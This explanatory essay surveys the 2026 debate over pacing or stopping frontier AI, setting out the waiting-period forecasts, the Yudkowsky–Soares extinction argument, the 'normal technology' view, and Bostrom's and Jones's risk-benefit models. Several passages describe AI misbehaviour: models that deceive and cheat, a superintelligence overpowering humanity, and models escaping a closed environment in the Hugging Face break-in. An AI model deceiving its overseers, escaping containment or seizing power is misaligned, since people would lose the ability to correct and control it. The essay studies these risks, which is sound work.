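Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period as an experiment. Two groups of forecasters have estimated what such waits would achieve. Lifland's figures come from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses that group's model.

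| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

A 60-day wait can delay superintelligence by more than 60 days because it applies to one new model after another. But each wait slows progress by much less than 60 days, because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly behind. The forecasts are highly uncertain, and their similar results do not confirm each other, since they come from the same forecasting model. Still, the 60-day wait gains only about a third of a year, far less than the year or two Amodei hopes for. To gain that much time, the agency would have to lengthen the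 wait or the government would have to use its power to block training. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay in starting its next training run postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate.

Other company heads agreed with Amodei to different degrees. Axios reported that Altman said on 29 July that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI, though OpenAI's endorsement of the employees' letter had placed that need "at some point in the future". *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reprints a September reply in which Altman agreed outright that companies needed to pace the frontier and promised independent evaluators the same access that Amodei had offered. He did not specify a speed or a length of delay.

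Hassabis and Musk had been less visible in July. The day after the letter came out, Mowshowitz reported endorsements from only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, and noted that Musk's company was conspicuously missing. Both men then backed Amodei's call in September. All three rivals thus accepted the aim of pacing, but this commits a company to very little until someone sets a limit and checks that the company keeps to it.

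### The case for stopping

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI think no such limit would be enough. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. Their argument has three main steps.

Yudkowsky and Soares begin with training. Engineers grow a model by adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour improves, but they do not know what preferences those numbers give it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes. Humans came to like sweet food because it supplied energy, and then invented sweeteners that supply almost none. In the same way, a model may behave well in training because of preferences that would lead it to act very differently once it has more power and more options.

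Next they argue that a superintelligence with the wrong preferences would win a conflict with humanity. It would not need to hate humans to fight them, since they use matter and energy that it could put to other purposes, and they might build a rival or try to shut it down. Nobody can say exactly how it would win, but a chess player can be sure of losing to the best chess program without knowing which moves it will make.

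Finally, Yudkowsky and Soares say there would be no second try. Engineers normally learn from failures, but they can test their methods of control only on AI too weak to take over. The methods have to work the first time on AI strong enough to do so, because a failure would leave nobody to correct it. The two compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers cannot bring back for repair. They want an international treaty that monitors large concentrations of advanced chips, and they want states to be ready to destroy a data centre that violates it.

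The step about training has the most evidence behind it, since developers plainly get behaviour they did not intend. But whether an imperfect goal leads to extinction depends on how far a small fault grows as the system becomes more powerful, and the evolutionary comparison is only an analogy. The step about conflict assumes that humans would face a superintelligence without comparable help. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei expects well-built AI to be among the best defences against carelessly built AI. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that developers grow the defending systems by the same unreliable methods.

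The claim that there is no second try depends on how much researchers can learn from weaker systems. If models improve gradually and fail in similar ways at each stage, developers get many tries before a failure would be irreversible. If superintelligence behaves in new ways, success with earlier models proves little. Neither side can settle by reasoning alone which of these will happen. Amodei's own comparison can be used against him, because today's models might be as poor a guide to superintelligence as bacteria are to human minds. His best reply would be that today's models already deceive and cheat, which the models of 2023 could barely do, so researchers can at least study the faults that matter.

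The case for a halt does not need all three steps to be certain. A city would close Soares's bridge if it had a 10% chance of collapse, without waiting for the engineers to agree on 90%. The *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025, whose supporters included five Nobel laureates, relies on this weaker claim. It proposes prohibiting the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it.

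Both conditions have to hold, so even a superintelligence that scientists agreed was safe would need public support. The ban has no end date, unlike the six-month pause requested in 2023, and experts who disagree as widely as those in the surveys could take a very long time to reach consensus. Critics, including Dean Ball, objected that the statement didn't explain how a moratorium would work and that one would be hard to carry out. According to the Center for AI Safety, supporters answered that broad agreement on the aim would motivate people to work out the details. Nine months later, Ball signed the employees' letter because he wanted such details worked out for a slowdown.

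### Why the two camps disagree

The statistician Olle Häggström, who objects to pacing, compares the situation to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In September he wrote that Amodei wanted to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to about 50, when the driver ought to stop. After the promise of a 14-day wait, Häggström (2026) revised the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. The analogy supports stopping if nobody can learn where the edge is by moving forward. But a driver who sees a little further with each metre has a reason to creep ahead, and Amodei thinks researchers are in that position.

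Lifland disagrees because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China, so the United States could not do it alone. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) give this approach some support in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, arguing that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence and that an American rush to build it could provoke the race Americans fear.

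Amodei answers that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable. He fears that authoritarian states would get ahead, and he thinks that a halt would deny the world great benefits and that careful companies can build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster, and thinks that good safeguards, careful training and a willingness to hold models back can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that careless companies could make matters much worse and that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems. But he objects that Amodei asserts without argument that the same care will be enough for superintelligence. The criticism is fair, but Yudkowsky and Soares have not demonstrated that it won't be enough.

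Despite the dispute, the camps want some of the same things. Lifland supports Amodei's risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and a treaty to stop development would need compliance checks much like those the employees requested. Micah Carroll of OpenAI signed their letter with either a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban in mind, while a colleague who goes by viemccoy opposed stopping. If talks failed and China seemed set on racing, Lifland would fall back to a position close to Amodei's and resume development as slowly as the United States could without losing. Yudkowsky and Soares reject any such fallback because they expect everyone to die no matter which country builds superintelligence first.

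## The case that AI will spread slowly enough to manage

Advocates of a slowdown worry about how fast models improve, but Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, think how fast AI spreads matters more. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they predicted that AI would take decades to transform the economy because people and organisations change slowly. They call AI normal because they see it as a tool that people can and should control, not as something like a new species. The term does not imply that AI is unimportant, since they also apply it to electricity and the internet.

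Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) summarized their thesis in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*: "Benefits and risks are realized when AI is deployed, not when it is developed." Between a new capability and its effects, companies have to build products, customers have to learn to use them, and governments can step in. The prediction that AI will spread slowly therefore doesn't require models to stop improving. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, interest in the thesis surged, and Narayanan and Kapoor warned new readers that they might have misunderstood it.

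### From invention to diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from research to social change into four stages. Invention produces a new method, and innovation turns it into products. Adoption begins when people and firms decide to use the products, and diffusion follows as whole industries adapt to them. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, illustrates the stages with programming. The language model is the invention, a code editor with built-in AI is the product, and people who make simple apps with it are early adopters. Society would have adapted once people took highly personalised software for granted.

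Different factors limit the speed of each stage in the spread of AI. Customers need time to learn what a new model is good for, and some changes require many organisations to act together. For example, American air traffic controllers still depend on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone involved knows how much the delay in replacing it costs.

The standard historical example is the electric factory. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882. Around 1895, according to the dates in *Industry & Innovation*, factory owners were replacing the steam engine with one large electric motor that turned the same overhead shafts and leather belts. A breakdown could still stop the whole floor. In the early 1900s, some owners divided the building into zones, each with its own motor. The large gains came when every machine had its own motor, because managers could then arrange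 machines in the order of the work instead of lining them up under a shaft.

The economic historian Paul David, in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), found that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in US factories in 1899 and about half by around 1920. Manufacturing productivity surged only in the 1920s, about forty years after Edison's power station opened. Narayanan and Kapoor stress that owners also had to change how they hired, trained and supervised workers, which they could learn to do only by experimenting.

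AI needs less building work than electricity did, since most offices already have computers. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies can now offer a new capability to hundreds of millions of people immediately, whereas early internet users had to wait for cheaper computers and faster connections. They think this has made diffusion slightly faster, and made it feel much faster because people must keep deciding whether to use each new tool. Electricity's forty-year timeline is better read as a warning against expecting quick results than as a forecast for AI.

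Adoption is slowest where mistakes have serious consequences. One example is a program from Epic, an American maker of hospital software, that was meant to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly been detecting cases doctors were already treating. Experiences like this make hospitals cautious, as do malpractice law and medical device regulation. Most American doctors use AI, but for many this means transcribing notes. In 2024, only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, compared with 11% the year before.

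Narayanan and Kapoor apply similar reasoning to invention. They expect that AI able to do nearly everything people do would have to learn from real-world experience, so each advance could come only after people had put the last one to use. *Lab vs. Life* raises a good objection: an AI that became superhuman at coding might acquire general skills, such as planning, that let it advance in other fields with little feedback.

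### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI system's capabilities from its power to change the world. A model that could run a bank perfectly has no power over the bank's money until somebody connects it to the accounts. AI systems can therefore become more capable while people keep the power. The Ezra Klein Show named its October 2026 interview with Narayanan, *Intelligence Isn't Power*, after this distinction.

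*AI as Normal Technology* lists methods of control that are familiar to engineers. Auditors check what a system has done, fail-safes stop it when something goes wrong, and the principle of least privilege limits its access to what its task requires. None of these depends on the system having good goals. In the 2025 guide, the two wrote that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They also expect controlling AI to become a growing part of people's jobs.

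Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that greater capability will often give AI a decisive advantage over people. A computer beats people at chess because it can examine far more moves. But extra computation soon stops helping to forecast elections, because they depend partly on things nobody can know in advance. Narayanan and Kapoor make two testable predictions: AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams at forecasting such events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

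It is easier to ensure that people can keep control of AI than to ensure that they want to. A bank that connects its model to the accounts gives the model power voluntarily, and may gain a competitive advantage by doing so. Bengio and colleagues feared this kind of gradual surrender of control in 2023.

### Resilience instead of restriction

The slow spread of AI does little to protect people from criminals. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their account of the labour market in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) but thought that AI's risks could justify extraordinary restrictions. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about misuse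 depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability.

Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to invest in resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, instead of trying to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. Controls on nuclear weapons work to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. The two see no comparable bottleneck for AI. The main techniques are public, and models that anyone can download are at most a few months behind the best. A government determined to keep capabilities scarce would have to license models, restrict downloads and perhaps control what researchers publish, and one discovery that made training cheaper could make those controls ineffective.

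Kapoor and Narayanan draw encouragement from computer security. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find software flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders benefited more than attackers because they had better access to the systems they were testing. Undefended systems were still at risk on the early internet, when fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. The two expect AI to upset the balance between attackers and defenders again, and they want AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids as well as technology companies. For biological weapons, they favor screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, since an attacker needs supplies, equipment and practical skill as well as information.

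They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it restricts activity before there is evidence of harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal democratic procedure. The second criterion applies well to misuse, where a criminal does the damage with a company's tool. It applies poorly to loss of control, because a company whose own model escapes during a test is responsible for the consequences. A law that let regulators block such tests would still be precautionary, but it would place the burden on the company responsible.

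Resilience also requires agencies, legislators, hospitals and local utilities to act competently, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US federal government is not known for doing so. They sensibly argue that the country should get better at ordinary policymaking, but the optimistic case then depends on a reform that has not happened. The same institutional slowness that protects people by delaying a hospital's use of unreliable AI also endangers them by delaying its security repairs.

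Extra time could help defenders with this. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner agrees that restrictions cannot hold for long, because a task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a gaming chip within a couple of years. She treats that interval as an "adaptation buffer" in which people can build defences before a dangerous capability becomes cheap. Kapoor and Narayanan also see some value in testing models before release if it gives defenders a head start. A modest slowdown at the frontier is compatible with resilience, though it would achieve little if nobody used the time to prepare.

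### What the evidence on diffusion shows

ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this figure counts everyone who tried it, and that reaching 200 million seems to have taken another year. They put more weight on how deeply people use AI. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day. A survey in August 2024 found that 40% of US adults used generative AI, but that the tools assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. If AI made people 25% more productive in those hours, national output per hour would rise by about 0.1% to 0.9%.

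Those figures are old for such a fast-moving technology, so the economic statistics of 2026 are more useful. In May, Thompson noted average economic growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to automation. Growth then reached an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, as Axios reported in November, but part of that came from companies building data centres rather than from customers getting more done with AI. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics found that output per hour in nonfarm businesses rose 2.1% from a year earlier, a rate at the low end of its range over the past two years.

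Studies of AI at work give a mixed picture. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that an AI assistant helped customer-support workers resolve 15% more problems per hour, with the largest gains among the least experienced. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in occupations exposed to AI to official records, and found that chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or hours by the end of 2024. In an experiment METR ran in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. When METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, some programmers refused to do certain tasks without AI, which suggests that such results can go out of date quickly.

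This evidence makes a sudden transformation of the whole economy by 2026 very unlikely. But it cannot show that the next few years will look the same. Productivity rises and falls for many reasons, and firms that are reorganising may spend time now on gains that come later. In 1905, for example, a statistician would have found little effect of electricity on factory output. National averages also hide the places where AI has spread fastest, such as Anthropic, where Claude writes most of the code. This matters because faster work at an AI company could lead to more capable AI.

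### Doubts that current methods are enough

Other researchers are calm because they think today's methods will never reach general intelligence. The best known is Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton for work on neural networks. He argues that text contains only a small part of what people and animals learn by watching and acting, and that a truly intelligent system would need a "world model", which predicts the results of possible actions so that the system can plan. His paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes a design that learns from data such as video and predicts the important features of what comes next without predicting every detail. Around the end of 2025 he left Meta, where he had been chief AI scientist, to found a company that builds world models.

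Several of his earlier claims about language models now look wrong. In January 2022 he said that no model trained on text alone, however powerful, would learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. Chatbots could soon answer questions about such situations easily. In 2023 he argued that errors must accumulate in long answers. If each token (a word or word fragment) has a chance *e* of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, an answer of *n* tokens stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With *e* at one in a thousand, that gives 37% for a thousand tokens and almost zero for ten thousand. The formula is right, but it assumes that a model never corrects a mistake. Models now correct mistakes, since they could not otherwise manage the hours-long software tasks in METR's tests.

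LeCun's narrower claim, that language models lack the understanding of the physical world that a robot or a general intelligence would need, could still be true even though those predictions failed. But frontier models would still pose risks, because Claude Mythos did not need general intelligence to find security flaws that experts had missed. Narayanan and Kapoor do not rely on LeCun's argument, since they expect AI's effects to come slowly even if capabilities keep advancing quickly.

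### Harm without diffusion

The Hugging Face break-in is the clearest problem for the claim that risks arise at deployment. OpenAI had not yet released one of the models involved, so hardly anyone outside the company could have used it. The only technology that had to be widespread was the internet, which had already been spreading for decades. Slower adoption of AI elsewhere, such as in hospitals, would not have made the break-in any less likely.

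Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power still helps explain the incident. OpenAI gave the models tools and a goal, and its closed environment failed to contain them. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) want the official investigations to examine the environment the company designed and its managers' decisions, because talk of rogue agents could give the company an excuse. Their position fits the view that people are responsible for controlling AI. The incident also suggests that control is harder than the 2025 guide implied, since a leading AI company failed to control a model it knew was skilled at hacking.

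A company can also use a model internally long before customers see it. The barriers that slow adoption in a hospital or a law firm are much weaker there, because the people who build the model are also its keenest users. Narayanan himself said in July that AI researchers were having to adapt before most other professions. Slow diffusion is therefore a good reason to expect gradual change in employment, but a weak reason to expect safety from misuse or loss of control. *AI is Not Normal Technology* similarly concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right about the labour market in 2035, but denies that this is the question that matters.

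### What the two camps agree on

Two weeks before *AI as Normal Technology* appeared, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and superintelligence soon follows. In November 2025 those three joined Narayanan, Kapoor and the researcher Nicholas Carlini to write *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything as well as the best people, but faster and cheaper. They also agreed that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived within a decade.

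The *AI 2027* team's median forecasts were 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

Their agreement on policy is more surprising. All of them considered alignment unsolved and wanted people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They opposed giving current systems autonomous control over nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions. They supported independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government, and they thought that improving AI rapidly in secret could be catastrophic. Many people who want a slowdown ask for the same measures, so governments could adopt them without first deciding who is right about the future.

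Events have moved faster than some of the shared forecasts. The group wrote that AI short of strong AGI would not be able to operate autonomously for long periods. Six months later, Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system for $916.92. In their newsletter, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues doubted much of Google's account, because the "single prompt" ran to thousands of lines and Google had not released the code. But they accepted the mounting evidence that agents could work alone, or almost alone, on certain tasks for very long periods. The group also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but Anthropic announced its models' attack on encryption more than two years before then.

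The camps disagree most sharply about recursive self-improvement. Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect automated research to bring rapid gains, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect a shortage of real-world data and other outside limits to restrain it. Narayanan and Kapoor admitted in 2025 that they were more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happened. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) defended their framework as correct "unless and until" there is such a break with the past.

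In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced in November a research organisation whose work will include measuring progress towards it. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that frontier agents wrote. These rejections do not refute Amodei's belief that the process has already begun, because AI can speed up research a great deal while people still choose the questions.

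## The case that slowing down costs more than it saves

Some opponents of a slowdown want AI sooner because they expect it to become extraordinarily powerful. Marc Andreessen, a technology investor who sits on Meta's board, wrote in his 2023 manifesto that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". Others worry that if American companies slow down, China will take the lead. A slowdown that every country joined would remove that worry but would still delay AI's benefits.

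### Lives and income lost to delay

Yudkowsky and Soares say that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) replies that everyone also dies if nobody builds it. He notes that about 170,000 people die every day, so if superintelligence could cure all diseases and reverse ageing, each day's delay in building it would lead to up to that many preventable deaths.

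Amodei shares much of this hope. He began his career as a biologist looking for treatments for diseases that had affected him and his family, and he moved to AI because he thought it would eventually do the most to speed up that work. In early 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said that medicine had so far solved the simple diseases, such as infections, and that AI might solve cancer, Alzheimer's and schizophrenia. Even so, a delay could account for at most 170,000 deaths a day. Narrower medical AI might prevent some of those deaths, and the *Statement on Superintelligence* would still let companies build it.

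The economist Tyler Cowen is more concerned with growth. In a 2026 keynote he called AI "plan A" for avoiding a fiscal crisis, according to New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026). But he expects human bottlenecks to limit the gain, with annual growth rising only from about 2% to 2.5%. After thirty years, that would make people about 16% richer than they would otherwise be. Delaying the faster growth by a year would leave incomes about half a percent lower from then on, which is a real loss but a small one compared with a risk of extinction.

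Pethokoukis (2026), in *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement*, traces calls for a permanent ban on superintelligence to a dislike of the risk and disruption that come with a dynamic economy. One objection to such a ban is that it would give up all the benefits of superintelligence. That objection has much less force against Amodei's plan, because a wait of 60 or 90 days would only postpone them.

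Andreessen has compared resistance to AI to Britain's "red flag" laws, which required a man with a flag to walk ahead of a motor vehicle. John Q points out in *The red flag (not that one)* (2026) that those laws were a response to steam traction engines, and that Britain dropped the flag in 1878, before Karl Benz built his first petrol car. Britain abolished speed limits in 1931. Cars killed more than 7,000 people in 1934, and in 1935 the government introduced a limit of 30 miles per hour in built-up areas. Police enforced it, and road deaths fell by more than 10% in the first year. So a speed limit can save lives without stopping a technology. This history gives less support to acting before harm is proven, because Britain was able to correct its mistake after seeing how many people had died.

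### How much risk faster growth is worth

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. The 2023 working-paper version starts with an AI that raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Jones calls his risk figures "completely made up" and uses them only to show what the answer depends on.

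To compare the gain with the risk, he needs a value for life. Americans' willingness to pay for safety implies that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times the average American's annual consumption of $40,000. A 1% chance of losing that year is therefore as bad as losing 6% of a year's consumption. The AI adds 10% to consumption, so it is worth using. But as people grow richer, they value a year of life at a higher multiple of their consumption. Once the multiple reaches ten, the 1% risk offsets the AI's entire gain, and society should stop using it.

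How soon that happens depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls, which economists describe with a number called gamma (γ). If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. A year of life is then worth 6 + ln *c* years of consumption, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's. This value reaches ten when ln *c* = 4, when people consume about 55 times as much as today. At 10% growth a year this takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction along the way is 1 − *e*^(−0.4), or about one in three.

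If γ is 2, each doubling of consumption adds half as much wellbeing as the one before. Wellbeing is 7 − 1/*c*, which is 6 today and can never exceed 7. The value of a year of life is 7*c* − 1, which reaches ten when consumption has risen by 57%. Society should then stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, it costs 12% of consumption from the start, which is more than the AI adds, so society should not use the AI at all, whether γ is 1 or 2.

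Jones then considers the case where AI also lengthens life. He assumes that society faces the whole risk at once, when it adopts the AI, and that consumption would grow at 2% a year without AI. The table shows the highest chance of extinction worth accepting. In the last column, AI halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Unlimited consumption at once | Growth of 10% and half the death rate |
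|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth is worth only a small risk of extinction, because wellbeing is already close to its ceiling. But extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does, and they can be weighed directly against the years that extinction would take away.

Jones's formula can also separate the two benefits. With γ at 2, longer life without extra growth would justify a risk of about 26%, while growth at Cowen's 2.5% with no change in the death rate would justify less than 1%. The case for taking a large gamble on AI therefore depends almost entirely on medicine, unless γ is close to 1. Jones finds that assumption unappealing, because with γ at 1 a society would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for unlimited consumption.

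The calculation compares using AI with never using it, so it does not show what would be lost by delaying. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait while safety research lowers the risk. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* (2024) adds the option of a pause, and a correction from August 2025 shows that pausing is the best choice under some assumptions. Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. He notes that many people would think extinction far worse because nobody would be left to carry on.

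### When to launch

Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who will certainly die without a dangerous operation but might die during it. He assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left, and that superintelligence would cut everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them about 1,400 years. Launching a superintelligence that has a chance *x* of killing everyone would then raise life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which holds for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the risk would have to be below 33%.

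Those limits apply to a choice between launching now and never launching. Like the patient, humanity could also wait for a safer operation. The table shows the delay that would maximise life expectancy in Bostrom's basic model, depending on the risk today and the share of the remaining risk that safety research removes each year.

| Yearly cut in the remaining risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today |
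|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |

If a launch has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and that risk falls by a tenth each year, waiting a year lowers it by two percentage points. But Bostrom assumes that one person in 40 dies during that year, and an immediate launch would have had an 80% chance of saving them, so waiting also loses about two points. The gain and the loss nearly cancel, which is why the best delay is only eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, the first year of waiting gains five points and loses little more than one, so a long delay makes sense. After 9.4 years, the chance that the launch kills everyone would still be about 19%. If research lowers the risk by only 1% a year, the reduction is too small to justify the deaths that occur during the wait.

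An annual death rate of one in 40 is too high for judging a short delay. Bostrom gets it by assuming that everyone has the same chance of dying every year, set so that people live 40 more years on average. Most people alive today will not die for decades. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. At that rate, waiting a year in the 20% case loses about 0.6 percentage points and still gains two, so the best delay would be years rather than months.

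In a more detailed version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom assumes that researchers will learn fastest once they can study the finished system, so he favours building it quickly and pausing before release. In one of his examples, the system is five years away, and launching it today would carry a 20% risk. If developers could build it immediately, they should do so and then pause for 1.3 years.

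Amodei also wants researchers to learn from capable models, but he would slow down before those models become dangerous. Bostrom's plan depends on whether companies can safely hold a finished superintelligence while they study it, and the Hugging Face break-in is a reason to doubt they could. Bostrom himself warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

He adds that old, sick or poor people have more to gain from an early launch than young and comfortable people. Häggström writes in *Full speed ahead* that, at 58, he fears AI will kill him before he reaches 65, and he finds the paper's support for acceleration abhorrent.

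Bostrom makes clear that the paper also leaves out future generations. This omission matters a great deal because extinction would prevent every later life, while a delay would only postpone the benefits. In 2003, Bostrom showed that when future people count, even a very long delay can be right if it makes extinction less likely.

### The race with China

Delaying a launch to make it safer makes sense only if nobody else launches first. In a March 2026 column for The Free Press, *How to Lose the AI Arms Race*, Cowen argued that the government might be tempted to slow AI but that America's enemies would not. He made a similar case against the proposed six-month pause in *By Pausing AI, We'd Only Be Hurting Ourselves* (2023), and added that politicians might extend a pause indefinitely because nobody had said what proof would allow work to resume.

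President Donald Trump takes a similar view. Rendall and colleagues quote his slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his insistence that the United States is ahead of China and will stay ahead. On the day companies signed the White House accord in September, he promised not to "stifle" AI. Basu (2026) sums up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and letting companies police themselves.

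David Sacks, Trump's adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start". In August, Sacks had objected that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that issue driving licences (Fortune, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, 2026). Amodei replied that whether regulation does harm depends on its content.

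In a column excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *The AI arms race* (2026), Cowen writes that the biggest risk is that the government with the most powerful AI "becomes the bad guy itself". Besides wanting the American government to win, he wants private companies to move fast and the public to stay suspicious of what the state does with their work.

How much time the United States could lose without falling behind China depends on the size of its lead. The best Chinese models are open-weight, which means anyone can download them. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the leading one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on general benchmarks. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Epoch AI found a gap about twice as long in cybersecurity.

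Both estimates cover only released models. American companies have stronger models that they have not released, so their real lead may be longer, unless Chinese companies are holding back just as much. Chinese developers may be progressing quickly partly because they can learn from American models. If so, slower American progress would slow them too, and they would find it harder to overtake American companies than to follow them.

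Chinese companies also depend on American chips. In his 2025 interview, Amodei explained why this still mattered after DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had produced a strong model cheaply. He said the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling by about three quarters each year, so every company could do more with the same money. But at any given time, a company with more chips could still train a better model. He concluded that export controls had become more important.

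Chinese companies had been getting round those controls by renting American chips in data centres abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot, the company behind Kimi, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access completely. If that forecast is right, the US government can lengthen the American lead by enforcing the rule. This is why Amodei wants to combine export controls with pacing.

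### How a lead could be used

A country can use a lead to build more powerful models or to make its existing ones safer. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day waiting period would cause a delay of about four months. That is longer than Raschka's three-month lead but shorter than Epoch AI's estimate of six or seven months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would fit within either lead, even if every American company adopted it. The argument about China therefore does not rule out a short slowdown, even if the United States acts alone.

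This argument is much stronger against a slowdown of many years, which Lifland thinks is necessary because he doubts that researchers could be confident of aligning superintelligence within a year or two, even with AI helping them.

How much a lead of a few months matters also depends on how AI develops. If AI spreads as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, being three months behind would do a country little harm. A small lead could become decisive if AI began to improve itself rapidly, because the first country to reach that point might pull far ahead. But winning the race would also be most dangerous then, because people would have the least time to check each new model before it built the next.

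Rendall and colleagues argue that only one side can win a race, and it may not be the United States. They add that racing could make war more likely, because rivals would find it hard to judge each other's strength and might let AI make decisions about nuclear weapons. And if the winner lost control of its superintelligence, it would gain no power over its rival.

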